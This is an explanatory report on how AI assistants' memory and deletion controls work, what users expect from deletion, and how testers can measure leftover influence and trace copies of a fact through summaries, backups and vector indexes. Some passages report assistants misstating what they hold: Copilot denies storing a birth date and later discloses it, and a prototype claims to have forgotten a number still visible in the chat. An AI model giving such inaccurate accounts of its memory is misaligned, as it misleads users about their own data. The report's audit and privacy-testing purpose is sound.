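# Testing whether AI assistants' memory controls and deletion work as users expect

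## How assistants remember between conversations and what their controls do

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot can carry information about a person from one conversation to the next. Someone who mentions a diet or an illness may get answers that take it into account two months later. All four companies let users view what the assistant has gathered about them, delete parts of it, and turn the feature off. Whether these controls work as users expect has to be tested, because a single fact can be stored in several places and most of the controls act on only one of them. The natural starting point for a test is what each company promises its controls will do.

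### The stateless model and the assembled prompt

A large language model, the program that writes an assistant's replies, is stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing between requests. Its weights (the numbers set during training) don't change when people talk to it, and for each reply it has only its training and the text sent with the request. This is true even within a single conversation. When a user sends a third message, the product resends the first two messages and their replies along with the new one. If the product left out the earlier messages and replies, the model would answer as though the conversation had just begun.

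The memory that users notice, called assistant memory here, is information about them that the product stores outside the model and puts into later conversations. *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Anthropic's help page for Claude's memory, makes the same distinction in passing when it calls Claude without memory a "stateless chat interface".

The mechanism was easiest to see in February 2024, when OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), by the software developer Simon Willison, shows that OpenAI added a tool named "bio" to the system prompt, the instructions that begin every conversation. When the model sent text to the tool, ChatGPT stored it and added it to the context of later conversations. This made the prompt longer without changing the model. Microsoft similarly says that Copilot's saved memories "become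 part of the context" it uses to generate responses.

The prompt, meaning the whole text that the model gets for one reply, can now draw on a good many stores:

- the current chat, and any custom instructions that the user has typed into the settings;
- saved memories, which are separate, listed items about the user that the product keeps until someone deletes them;
- a text about the user that a background process writes after going through many past chats;
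- passages from past chats that a search turns up at the moment of the question;
- files that the user has uploaded, and content from connected apps such as Gmail.

Anthropic says Claude's search uses retrieval-augmented generation, which finds stored passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. Such systems commonly use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts, so a question about dinner can find a message about lentils even if the two share no words. Claude shows the search as a step in the conversation, while ChatGPT's additions from past chats are less visible. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* compares these additions to custom instructions, which also enter a new conversation without the user doing anything.

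ChatGPT does not put everything it has stored about a user into every prompt. According to OpenAI's main help page on memory, *Memory in ChatGPT*, it looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve a response and does not go through the user's history each time. If a fact would not have been useful in an answer, its absence is therefore little evidence that the fact is gone.

### One fact, from a message to a recipe

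OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 account of how ChatGPT's memory developed, uses the example of a user who says she is vegetarian. Suppose she says it in a chat about weeknight cooking. Her message is the source record, meaning the original message, file or saved item in which the user gave a piece of information. ChatGPT can leave out meat for the rest of that chat without any memory, because her message is still in the prompt.

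If she then asks ChatGPT to remember the fact, or the system selects it as worth keeping, ChatGPT writes a saved memory, perhaps just "Is vegetarian". The background process may also later add her diet from the chat to its description of her, alongside her job and travel plans. Both are derived memories, which the system makes from a source record. If the system derives nothing, the fact stays only in her chat history, where a search may later find it.

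Some weeks later she opens a new chat and asks for meal prep ideas without mentioning her diet. The product treats the diet as relevant and adds it to the prompt in one of these forms, and the model writes vegetarian recipes. OpenAI gives this case as an example of what it can evaluate, namely whether the model's meal prep suggestions suit a vegetarian user. OpenAI also notes that ChatGPT may use dietary preferences to word its web search if she asks for a restaurant.

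The recipes look the same whichever store supplied the fact that she is vegetarian, so she cannot tell from the answer alone which one it was. If the reply opens by mentioning that she is vegetarian, the fact is now also recorded in a second chat, which the assistant can draw on in later conversations.

The other assistants would store her fact in different places. In *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, Google gives "Always give me vegetarian recipes" as an example of something to save, and this would go in a list of things she had asked Gemini to keep. Claude saves memories by topic during the chat. Anthropic excludes health and religious beliefs from memory unless the user opts in, so a plain food preference would presumably be saved, but a diet she explained by her faith or an illness might not be. Google's default is the opposite. It warns in its *Gemini Apps Privacy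 Notice* that when the Memory feature is on, Gemini may use sensitive information from her chats to personalize its answers.

### Three stages of ChatGPT's memory

ChatGPT's memory has changed design twice, and each change altered what a user could inspect. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a test with a small share of users in February 2024. The company dates the full launch to April of that year, and free users had the feature by September. At this stage, memory consisted only of saved memories. The model wrote them only during a conversation, and mostly on a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI has since criticized this design, comparing it to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest, and saying that the notes went stale. But the list had a great advantage for user control, because a user could read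 all of it and delete individual items.

In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past chats beyond the list of memories that users could see and delete. It used the first version of what it calls dreaming, a background process that goes through chat history and curates memories without anyone asking. This gave users a second kind of memory, which OpenAI called insights from past chats and which changed as the process ran again. Paying users got this first, and free users got a lighter version in June 2025 that gave only short-term continuity.

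The third stage began on 4 June 2026, when *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the rebuilt system. The first version of dreaming had supplemented the saved list, and OpenAI judged that it was never good enough to replace it. The new version can work without the list. It also updates its notes as time passes, so that a note about going to Singapore in July becomes, after the trip, a note that the user went there in July 2026. OpenAI cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth of the earlier amount, which made it practical to offer them the system too. Users can review what the assistant has gathered about them in a readable memory summary. Where OpenAI offers the option, they can still switch back to the old list.

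OpenAI compares the three stages on how well ChatGPT carries facts forward, follows preferences and keeps up with the passage of time. It reports gains, but none of these measures covers whether a deleted fact stays deleted. The closest example to forgetting in the announcement is an instruction not to bring up someone called Stan again, which OpenAI classes as a preference. To follow it in later chats, the system presumably must keep a note mentioning Stan.

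### What each ChatGPT control does and leaves alone

The table lists the controls' effects as OpenAI documents them, mostly on its main memory page. The details on deleted chats come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and those on temporary chats come from its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. A temporary chat does not create or update memories, though it may still use existing ones. Some accounts do not have all of the controls.

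| Control | What it does | What it leaves alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete a chat | Removes the chat from the account at once and schedules it for permanent deletion | Any separate saved memory that came from the chat; files saved to the user's Library |
| Delete a saved memory | Stops ChatGPT from using that item to personalize answers | Mentions of the same information in past chats |
| "Don't mention this again" | Reduces future references to the information | The chat, file or email that holds it |
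| Turn Memory off | Stops ChatGPT from using or creating memories, apart from limited safety uses | Past chats, from which ChatGPT may create new memories if the user turns Memory on again |
| Turn "Reference chat history" off | Schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion | The chats themselves; saved memories |
| "Delete and turn off memory" | Switches Memory off and erases the remembered details that the summary displays | Past chats |
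| Temporary chat | Adds nothing to memory; in "Unpersonalized" form, uses none either | Existing memories, which the "Personalized" form can use |
| Disconnect an app | Ends ChatGPT's future access to the app | Past chats that already used the app's content |

No single control in the table removes every record of the vegetarian user's diet. A saved memory can remain after she deletes the cooking chat, and if she deletes only the saved memory, her original sentence stays in the chat, which ChatGPT can still draw on. To remove something fully, OpenAI tells users to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, then clear it from the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), Library files and connected apps. Its shorter page on saved memories lists only the first two steps. A user who follows that page but has also uploaded a meal plan would leave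 a copy behind while believing, with some justification, that she had done what OpenAI asked.

She also cannot check the result by reading the memory summary. OpenAI says the summary does not include everything ChatGPT remembers. It may omit details that are less relevant, that do not suit a summary, or that come from sources the page does not list individually. The list of sources that sometimes appears below a reply may also not show every factor that shaped the answer. ChatGPT could therefore still remember her diet even if it appears in neither place.

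OpenAI says "Don't mention this again" will reduce ChatGPT's references to something it remembers, but doesn't promise to end them. The control doesn't change what information OpenAI holds. OpenAI says the control that sounds strongest, "Delete and turn off memory", deletes the remembered information *shown in the summary*, but it also says the summary is incomplete. It is therefore unclear whether the control deletes remembered information that the summary leaves out. OpenAI may well delete all of it, but the wording doesn't give testers enough reason to assume so.

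### Where Google, Anthropic and Microsoft differ

The assistants differ most in what happens when a user deletes a chat. Google says users can stop Gemini from personalizing with information from a past chat by deleting that chat. This is a promise about Gemini's later behaviour, and the passage does not say whether Google also erases the "personalized insights" that, according to another part of the notice, Memory generates from chats. Instructions that the user has explicitly saved stay until the user deletes them. Deleting a Gemini chat also deletes the documents and small apps created in it, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*, whereas a file in ChatGPT's Library remains after the chat that made it is deleted.

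Anthropic's rule is closer to OpenAI's, but blunter. When a user deletes a conversation, the memory entries Claude generated from it remain. She has to delete those herself, and can do so only while memory is on. Anthropic makes a stronger promise about visibility than OpenAI does, saying that the settings list everything Claude remembers, topic by topic. That promise doesn't cover searching past chats, which is a separate feature for paying users with its own switch. If a subscriber deletes the topic about her diet but keeps the cooking chat, the topic disappears from the list, but Claude can still find the sentence about her diet by searching.

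Microsoft's two main versions of Copilot have different rules. In the consumer app, users can delete saved memories one at a time from a list, and they delete chats separately. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for work accounts, also makes inferences from earlier chats, and these inferences are harder to access. Microsoft tells users who want to remove something completely to delete the saved memory and then turn off personalization from chat history, which deletes every inference, or to ask their IT administrator. Removing one wrong inference may therefore mean losing all the correct ones. If users only want Copilot to stop referring to a particular chat, Microsoft advises them to delete that chat.

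The controls for turning memory off differ mainly in what happens when the user turns memory back on. ChatGPT can rebuild its memory from any chats still in the history. Claude lets users pause or reset memory. Pausing keeps existing memories but stops Claude from using them, and conversations held during the pause never enter memory. Resetting permanently deletes all memories, including project memories, and Anthropic says the user then starts from scratch. In the consumer Copilot app, turning off saved memories deletes none of them. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, turning off chat-history personalization deletes the inferences drawn from chats after 30 days, unless the user turns the setting back on within that time.

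Google and OpenAI both say that disconnecting an app stops their assistants from getting more information from it but doesn't delete what they already have. To delete information that Gemini got from a connected app, a user must both disconnect the app and delete every chat that contains the information. Otherwise, Gemini might use it from a past chat or find it in the app again. Deleting the original email or photo can take days to affect Gemini. A Microsoft setting called "One shared experience" lets the company use Copilot chats to tailor what a person sees on Bing, Edge and MSN. The user has to turn this setting off separately from memory.

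All four companies also offer ways to keep a single conversation separate from memory, but the labels don't make clear what they do. These options can stop the assistant from using what it already remembers, from adding new memories, or both. The next table shows the two effects separately. The Claude entries draw on Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* as well as its main memory page.

| Kind of conversation | Uses existing memory? | Can later chats draw on it? |
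| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT temporary chat, "Personalized" | Yes | Only if the user saves it as a regular chat |
| ChatGPT temporary chat, "Unpersonalized" | No | Only if the user saves it as a regular chat |
| Gemini chat with Personal Intelligence (Google's name for its personalization features) off | No | Yes |
| Claude incognito chat | No, but Claude can read the user's profile preferences | No |
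| Claude chat with memory off | No | Yes, by searching past chats |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot temporary chat | No | No |

ChatGPT's personalized temporary chat uses stored information about the user but adds nothing to it. A Gemini chat with Personal Intelligence off does nearly the opposite, since it uses no stored information but may still inform a later chat. Gemini also has a temporary chat, which Google recommends for matters that the user does not want Gemini to remember. Claude's incognito chats still use profile preferences, so if the vegetarian user has written her diet there, an incognito chat can produce vegetarian recipes even when memory works exactly as Anthropic describes.

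### Controls that changed their meaning

Some of these rules have been stable. OpenAI said in its first announcement, in February 2024, that deleting a chat does not erase the memories from it, and it still tells users much the same. Other rules have been reversed. OpenAI's temporary chats at first used no memory, but since late August 2026 they can use it if the user picks the personalized option. Notebookcheck found both the personalized and non-personalized options on a free account in Germany on 29 August.

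Deleting a Claude chat no longer removes the memories drawn from it, except for a small number of business customers who remain on an older design. That design keeps a single summary, refreshed daily, and Anthropic still said in a summer 2026 version of its help page that deleted conversations dropped out of it within 24 hours. In the same version, Anthropic warned that an organization that turned memory off would permanently delete all its members' memories. Anthropic now says on the page that turning memory off deletes nothing, and that members can't view or delete their entries until an owner turns it back on. Microsoft made a similar change to Copilot. It said that Copilot in the older consumer app would forget its memories when the user turned personalization off. In the app Microsoft released on 18 August 2026, the memories remain until the user deletes them.

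In each of these cases, stored information now survives an action that used to remove it, or reaches a conversation that used to exclude it. The companies have also added controls over the same period, such as Claude's switch for a single chat, so users have not simply lost control. But a user who correctly learned what a button does in 2025 may be wrong about it today. Test results likewise apply only to one product, on one plan, on one date, so a tester has to record all three, along with the wording of the help page that day.

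## What users expect deletion to do and how to state it as a test

A control can work as its help page describes while most users misunderstand what happened to their information. In interviews and surveys from 2025 and 2026, users expected such different things from deletion that a tester has to define it before testing it.

### What users believe about memory and deletion

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese users, most of them students in their early twenties, with ChatGPT as the main example. They found four mental models of memory. Some users saw it as a buffer for a single dialogue that was cleared when they closed the chat. They might open a new chat when the assistant got stuck on a bad instruction. Others thought memory was part of the training data, so a private remark could be absorbed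 into the model and reach strangers. A more technical group thought the system processed what they typed. One of them described it extracting points and putting them in a separate "memory", which is close to how ChatGPT's saved memories work. Many did not know how memory worked, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

The buffer view was correct for ChatGPT before 2024 but is wrong when memory is on. A user who holds it has no reason to delete anything, because they think closing the chat is enough. Someone who thinks of memory as training may conclude that deletion comes too late. Zhang and colleagues don't count how many people held each view, and 18 participants would be too few for the shares to mean much.

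*Biased or Personalized?* (2026), another small study, looked at software development with ChatGPT. Of its 20 participants, 15 knew that information could carry over between conversations, but only 12 knew of features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. So even among people who worked with ChatGPT, some who knew that it remembered things didn't know they could control what it remembered.

Users also rarely ask for the memories they have. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed ChatGPT histories that 80 people had requested from OpenAI and donated. The histories of 65 donors contained a total of 2,050 memory entries. Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message that explicitly asked for a memory operation, and Dash and colleagues attribute the other 96% to ChatGPT's own initiative. The 4% is approximate because they found the requests by searching for trigger words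 such as "remember", "store" and "forget". The search would miss requests phrased in other words, and perhaps those in other languages, which matters because most of the donors lived in Europe. It could also count a message about a grocery store as a request. But only very large errors would change the overall finding. The figure covers only the older saved memories. A background process now writes ChatGPT's notes, so users presumably initiate even fewer of them. A user who never asked for a memory is unlikely to look for one after deleting the chat.

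The best numbers on deletion itself come from *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 211 UK adults who used chatbots at least monthly. Participants saw mock-ups of a settings page and were asked when, if ever, various things would happen after a user deleted all chats. About 88% expected the chat history to be permanently deleted within days, and most of them expected this immediately. About 43% expected the model to lose the patterns it had learned from those chats within days, while 47% thought this would never happen. The answers for deleting an account were similar. When asked about opting out of training, 36% thought it would also remove what the model had already learned.

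These answers seem to conflict with another result from the same survey, in which almost everyone (98%) thought information could remain in a trained model after the original was gone. People seem to accept this in the abstract and still expect a delete button to remove the information. Malki and colleagues did not ask about memories derived from a chat, so the survey can't show how many users would expect a saved memory such as "Is vegetarian" to disappear along with the cooking chat.

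Deletion is popular even among people who don't fully trust it. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) recruited 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional support. Each participant considered four of nine controls, imagining a new chatbot with one control at a time, and rated how it would change their willingness to use the chatbot and their sense of protection. Participants rated deleting a conversation and deleting the whole account about equally well. The odds of a higher rating for sense of protection were about a third as large for a memory switch as for deleting a conversation, and a quarter as large for a training opt-out.

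Some participants did not understand the opt-out. One was unsure whether training would affect "only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot". Participants seem to have been more torn than confused about the memory switch, because they wanted a chatbot that knew their history but worried about what it knew. About a third (121 people) doubted that privacy controls would work as promised. Kwesi and colleagues excluded anyone who failed two or more questions about what the controls do, so the public probably understands the controls less well than this sample did.

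*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that some women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health made a more basic mistake, assuming that sending a message such as "Delete" would remove their data.

### Five things "delete" can mean

These users disagree partly about facts and partly about what the word covers. It can mean at least five things:

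- **No longer shown:** the information has gone from the chat list, the saved memories and the memory summary.
- **No longer mentioned:** the assistant does not state the information, even when someone asks for it.
- **No longer used:** the information has no effect on the assistant's answers, including answers that never mention it.
- **No longer stored:** the company holds no copy, whether as a source record, a derived memory, a log or a backup.
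- **No longer in the weights:** any model that the company trained on the information has lost what it learned from it.

Information can meet one of these conditions and fail the next. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT disclosed drug use that was not in the visible memory, and that Copilot denied storing a birth date when asked directly but disclosed it under more adversarial questioning. So neither the list of memories nor the assistant's own denial reliably shows that information isn't stored.

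Users may not believe an assistant that says it has forgotten something. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) watched people try to manage a prototype assistant's memory. One participant asked it to forget a phone number, received a confirmation, and said "Let me test it." The assistant then claimed not to remember the number, which was still visible further up in the chat, and the participant did not believe it.

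The difference between mentioning a memory and using it is harder to see from the outside. In *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (2026), researchers blocked a model's attention to a stored record, and the model stopped giving exact answers about it. But when they had the model score a set of candidate answers, the scores for three of the queries still distinguished this memory from one that had never held the record. For the vegetarian user, the everyday equivalent would be an assistant that says it knows nothing about her diet but keeps suggesting vegetarian meals.

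Deleted information can be stored without being used, since a company can keep a deleted chat for some weeks without letting the assistant see it. If the company has already trained a model on the chat, erasing every copy of the text does not change the model.

The table matches some common expectations with the conditions that each one requires.

| What the user expects | No longer shown | No longer mentioned | No longer used | No longer stored | No longer in the weights |
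| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody who opens my account will come across it | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Every new chat starts from scratch | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The company erases what I told it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Opting out of training removes what the model already learned from me | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Deleting a chat removes it everywhere, including from the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

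Participants in the study by Kwesi and colleagues often worried about other people opening their account, and they were less concerned about hackers than about a "snoopy spouse". One pictured friends coming over and asking the chatbot questions about the account's owner. Clearing the chat list would not remove that risk, which ends only when the assistant stops mentioning the information.

Anyone can check what an account shows by looking at it. Checking storage or weights requires access to the company's systems or indirect methods. Mention and use affect the assistant's answers, so an outsider can measure them by asking it questions. Behavioural deletion means the assistant neither mentions nor uses the information, and so acts as if it had never been told.

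### Three matched accounts

The words "as if it had never been given the information" call for a comparison with something that did not happen. A tester can't observe how ChatGPT would have treated this particular user had she never mentioned her diet. But the tester can set up three accounts that match in everything except what happens to one piece of information:

- **N, never exposed:** the account never receives the information.
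- **K, exposed and kept:** the account receives the information and keeps it.
- **D, exposed and deleted:** the account receives the information, and the tester then deletes it with the control under test.

The accounts need the same plan and settings, and the same conversations on every other subject. Before starting, the tester decides which answers would reveal the information, whether by stating it directly or by reflecting it indirectly, such as a dinner plan without meat. After a waiting period, the tester asks the same questions from each account in new chats, repeating them many times because a model's answers vary between runs.

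If the letters N, K and D now stand for the share of telltale answers from each account, then

**residual influence = (D − N) / (K − N)**

The denominator is how much the memory changes the assistant's answers, and the numerator is how much of that change remains after deletion. A result of 0 means full behavioural deletion, at least on the questions asked, and 1 means that deletion had no effect.

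Suppose ChatGPT plans a meatless dinner in 30% of its answers to an account that never mentioned a diet, 90% to an account that keeps the memory, and 45% to an account after deletion. Residual influence is then (45 − 30) / (90 − 30), or 0.25. This could mean either that the account behaves as though it still had the memory a quarter of the time or that deletion weakened the memory's effect across all the answers, and the ratio can't distinguish between the two.

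The 45% rate would look like a serious failure without the never-exposed account, which would get meatless dinners 30% of the time anyway. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison on research systems, using invented secrets. A small open model recovered the deleted secret in roughly two thirds of cases after a single direct question, and the never-exposed controls never did, so guessing can't explain the result.

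The never-exposed account should lack only the information under test. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), which evaluates a memory design called DeLLM, uses a model with no memory as the best case for deletion. Such a model can't reveal a deleted fact from an earlier chat, but it also has no information about the user's job or travel plans. Its answers may therefore differ from those of the account where the fact was deleted for reasons unrelated to the deletion.

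The kept account guards against a false pass. If the assistant never picked up the diet, or the question doesn't bring it out, D will equal N even if the delete button does nothing. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (Ramesh, 2026) deals with this by requiring a record to pass a recall check, and in one model six of eight records passed. One participant in the study by Xu and colleagues, who had no training in experiments, had much the same idea. This person planned to ask the assistant about an ordinary fact and a protected one, and to trust the protection only if the assistant recalled just the ordinary fact.

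*AfterDeleteBench* reports that two thirds of deleted secrets were recovered, but it has no kept account to show how many the model would have recovered without deletion. If the model would have recovered all of them, residual influence is about 0.67. If it would have recovered only two thirds, residual influence is 1 and the deletion achieved nothing. The finding that deleted secrets come back is sound either way, but it doesn't show how much the deletion helped.

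Some researchers get the kept rate by measuring the same memory twice. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), for example, measures how often an agent leaks a planted secret before and after deletion. This works well in a research system. In a live account, however, the questions asked before deletion create new chats that may contain the information, and the company may update the product between the two rounds. Using a separate account that keeps the memory avoids both problems but takes more setup.

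In the deleted account, a tester who types "forget that I'm vegetarian" puts the fact into a new message, and a later leak could come from that message. To test the delete button, the tester should use it without repeating the fact. Typed requests should also be tested, since many users may rely on them, but in a separate test.

### When the ratio misleads

The ratio becomes unstable when K is close to N, because the tester is then dividing by a number near zero. If the two rates are equal, the ratio has no value at all. Its standard error, the usual measure of how far chance alone might move the result, is roughly

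**√(Var D + R² × Var K + (1 − R)² × Var N) / (K − N)**

where R is the residual influence and Var is the sampling variance of each rate. In the dinner example, with 100 independent answers from each account, the standard error is about 0.10, so the result of 0.25 would be compatible with anything from about 0.05 to 0.45. That is imprecise but usable. Now suppose that remembering the diet raised meatless dinners only from 30% to 36%. For the same ratio the standard error would be nearly 1, and the test could not tell perfect deletion from no deletion. Repeated answers from one account are also not fully independent, which makes the true uncertainty larger than the formula suggests.

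Choosing a better request usually helps more than collecting more answers. A tester can look for a request on which the kept account behaves very differently from the never-exposed one, or plant a canary, an invented detail so hard to guess that if it appears later, it must have come from what the tester planted. With a canary, N is practically zero and the ratio reduces to D / K. However, a canary mostly tests whether the assistant mentions a detail, not whether it uses it. A pet's made-up name will rarely change a dinner plan the way a diet would, so testing use requires ordinary facts, which bring a higher N.

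The ratio can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the deleted account gets meatless dinners only 20% of the time, against 30% for the never-exposed one, the ratio is about −0.17. This could be chance, but if it holds up over many answers, the assistant is steering away from vegetarian food because of something it still holds, and deletion has failed. Full behavioural deletion requires D to equal N, so a D below N is not a better result. A tester should report the ratio for each question, together with the three rates behind it, because positive and negative results can average out to zero.

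A disclosure also counts as a failure when the ratio is low. *AfterDeleteBench* counts every correct reconstruction of a deleted secret as a disclosure, whatever the rate in the control. This seems right for a passport number, where one leak in a hundred answers is serious even though the ratio would be close to 0.

### Inferences that users may want to keep

Users may not want full behavioural deletion, which undoes everything the assistant concluded from the deleted information. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drew inferences about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their chat histories, and the users rated 215 of these inferences. Average comfort was about 4 out of 5, and people reported more curiosity than distress. Fourteen of the 18 found at least one inference uncomfortable, but not all of them wanted it removed. Some wanted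 a wrong inference corrected or removed, while others accepted that an accurate one existed and wanted to limit who else could use it. Xu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a user generally wants health information kept out of memory but would like the assistant to remember an allergy.

The study by Monteiro and colleagues supports the objection less than it seems to, because its participants had not deleted anything. People can be comfortable with an inference and still want it deleted along with the conversation it came from. Several people interviewed by Zhang and colleagues wanted to see what the assistant had inferred about them and be able to delete it. The wish to keep inferences from advertisers is real, but it concerns sharing, which none of the five meanings of deletion covers, so it would need a separate test.

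The three-account standard is also less drastic than the objection assumes, because it lets the assistant keep any inference that the user's other conversations support. Suppose she deletes the cooking chat but has also asked several times for tofu recipes. The never-exposed account contains the tofu chats too, so ChatGPT may well plan meatless dinners for it. If it does, N is high, and D can be just as high with the ratio still at 0, because deletion only has to remove what the cooking chat contributed.

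This requires the tester to specify whether the user is deleting a message or asking the assistant to forget a fact, because forgetting a fact can require removing several messages. In the test material of *MemCut* (2026), as many as ten conversation turns can be evidence for a single fact, and making the assistant forget it can require removing up to five of them. If the user asks the assistant to forget that she is vegetarian, the never-exposed account must contain neither the cooking chat nor anything else that reveals her diet, so the deletion must also remove the tofu recipes.

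The remaining case is an inference that rests only on the deleted chat but that the user wants to keep, such as the allergy. She can ask for an exception, and the same ratio can test whether the assistant keeps the allergy or deletes too much. The ratio should be 0 for the information she deleted and 1 for the allergy, since the assistant should keep acting on the allergy exactly as the kept account does.

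If the user says nothing about exceptions, the tester has to assume a default. Removal is safer because she can tell the assistant about her allergy again in one sentence, but she can't easily remove an inference that she doesn't know it has kept. Several participants in the study by Xu and colleagues accepted some excess protection in the categories they had chosen because they could add missing information back.

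## Tracing every copy of a remembered fact

Comparing matched accounts can show that a deleted fact still affects an assistant's answers, but not which copy of the fact is responsible. It also misses copies that never reach the model. An auditor therefore starts with an inventory of every place the fact could be stored, what put it there, and which control, if any, removes it.

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) uses an invented example in which Alice tells her assistant that her new door code is 74200. The code is a canary that an auditor can trace by searching files for its exact digits.

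### From one message to a profile

The assistant stores a message in which Alice gives her door code. That evening, the model writes a summary of the day and a separate fact, "Alice's door code is 74200". A week later, it uses the summary to write an entry in a profile of Alice. Four texts now contain the code, and Alice wrote only one of them. If she deletes her message, the other three remain. If she also deletes the profile entry, the system may write it again from the summary at the next update.

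An auditor can't assume that a summary has dropped a detail like a door code. Ameur and colleagues planted 35 secrets in long conversations, each with a random five-digit number and an invented word. When a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote the memories, it copied the exact secret into a derived memory in 14 cases and mentioned at least the topic in 22. A model with 7 billion parameters, working on a larger set of conversations, copied 60 of 71 secrets exactly, and 68 when it wrote from four messages at a time instead of whole sessions. Commercial assistants use much larger models and have their own rules about what to save, so these rates may not apply to them.

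The auditor has to search for the subject as well as the digits. A search for 74200 would miss a summary that mentions only "a new door code", which still reveals something about Alice's home.

### Caches, logs, backups and connected apps

Running the service creates other copies, and Alice has no list of them. Whenever the assistant uses her door code, the product puts the code into another prompt. If the operator logs prompts, each use leaves a new copy, perhaps months after the original message. A cache, which holds recent data for quick reuse, may contain the retrieved memory or a finished answer that includes the code. Caches usually expire soon, but until then the assistant may keep using a memory that Alice has deleted. A tester who sees the code a minute after deletion should therefore ask again later before concluding that the failure is permanent.

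Deleting the code on Friday does not remove it from Thursday's backup. If the operator restores that backup after a fault, the code returns unless the operator repeats the deletion. Users can't find out whether a backup still holds their data by asking for it back. *Privacy by design means what it says on the tin* quotes a ChatGPT subscriber who lost years of work and asked OpenAI about it. OpenAI replied that it could not recover deleted chats and had no backup for that purpose. That rules out a recovery service for users, but it is weak evidence that no copies remain, since a company can have old backups that it can't search for one person's chat.

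Alice may also have put the code in a calendar entry that the assistant can read, or asked the assistant to email it to a guest. The inventory should list the calendar entry or email separately from anything the assistant took from it, because disconnecting the app deletes neither the original nor what the assistant took.

### Vectors that stay in the index after deletion

The assistant finds texts related to a question by searching a vector index, which holds the texts' embeddings. Many indexes use a structure called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which links each embedding to some of its nearest neighbours. A search follows these links towards the embeddings closest to the question. Removing an entry would break links that other searches need, so the software often only marks it as deleted and leaves it out of the results, which is called soft deletion.

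In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) looked for the leftover entries on disk. They stored 5,000 Wikipedia texts in ChromaDB, an open-source vector database, and deleted 500 of them with the normal command. ChromaDB stopped returning the deleted records, but its files had not shrunk, and a lower-level function could still read all 500 deleted embeddings, practically unchanged.

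Chakraborttii and colleagues found the same problem in FAISS, a search library. The HNSW index they used has no delete function, so an application can only hide an entry. The evidence on a third system, Weaviate, is weaker. They could not extract its vectors and inferred that they remained because the files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion. Some databases remove deleted entries in a later clean-up, and file size alone can't show whether or when that happens. The researchers did not test Pinecone or Qdrant, two other vector databases, and their results don't show how ChatGPT or Gemini stores embeddings.

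An operator can remove the leftover vectors by rebuilding the index from the remaining records. Rebuilding does not change earlier copies of the index, so a backup can still contain the embedding of Alice's message.

The assistant no longer retrieves soft-deleted entries, so they are mainly a danger if someone obtains the files, but they might still affect what it does retrieve. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) deleted records from ChromaDB and measured how far the retrieved passages shifted in meaning. The shift exceeded their baseline in 53 of 54 comparisons, although the deleted record never appeared. But even a perfect deletion causes some shift, because another passage moves up to fill the gap. To show that the deleted record still has an influence, a tester would need to compare the results with those from an index that never contained it.

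### Recovering text from an embedding

A leftover embedding matters because people can often recover the original text from it. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, using a method called Vec2Text. One model makes a first guess at the text. The method then computes the embedding of that guess and compares it with the stored one, and a second model uses the difference to correct the guess. After many rounds, Vec2Text exactly recovered 92% of texts that were 32 tokens long, or roughly two dozen words. A replication in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) recovered 94%, but in another setting it recovered only 3.4%, compared with 14.8% in the original.

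The best guide to the embeddings that companies sell today is a test by Elaasar and Lopes (2026) in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of a saved memory. From OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small embeddings, they recovered the exact text of 47.4% of health-related prompts, 24.5% of general prompts and 9.8% of short pieces of program code. Health questions often begin with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which may have made them easier to guess. The test allowed only five rounds of correction, so an attacker who used more rounds might recover more text.

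Numbers seem to be much harder to recover. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure them separately, but Chakraborttii and colleagues did in 1,000 invented patient records. They recovered the patient's last name in 49.9% of cases but no dates of birth or medical record numbers. On real intensive-care notes, the same method recovered almost nothing until they retrained it on medical text. A thief who has only the embedding of Alice's message may therefore learn that it concerns a door code without learning the code. Better methods could change this. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes one called Zero2Text that needs no training or leaked examples, only the ability to query the embedding model.

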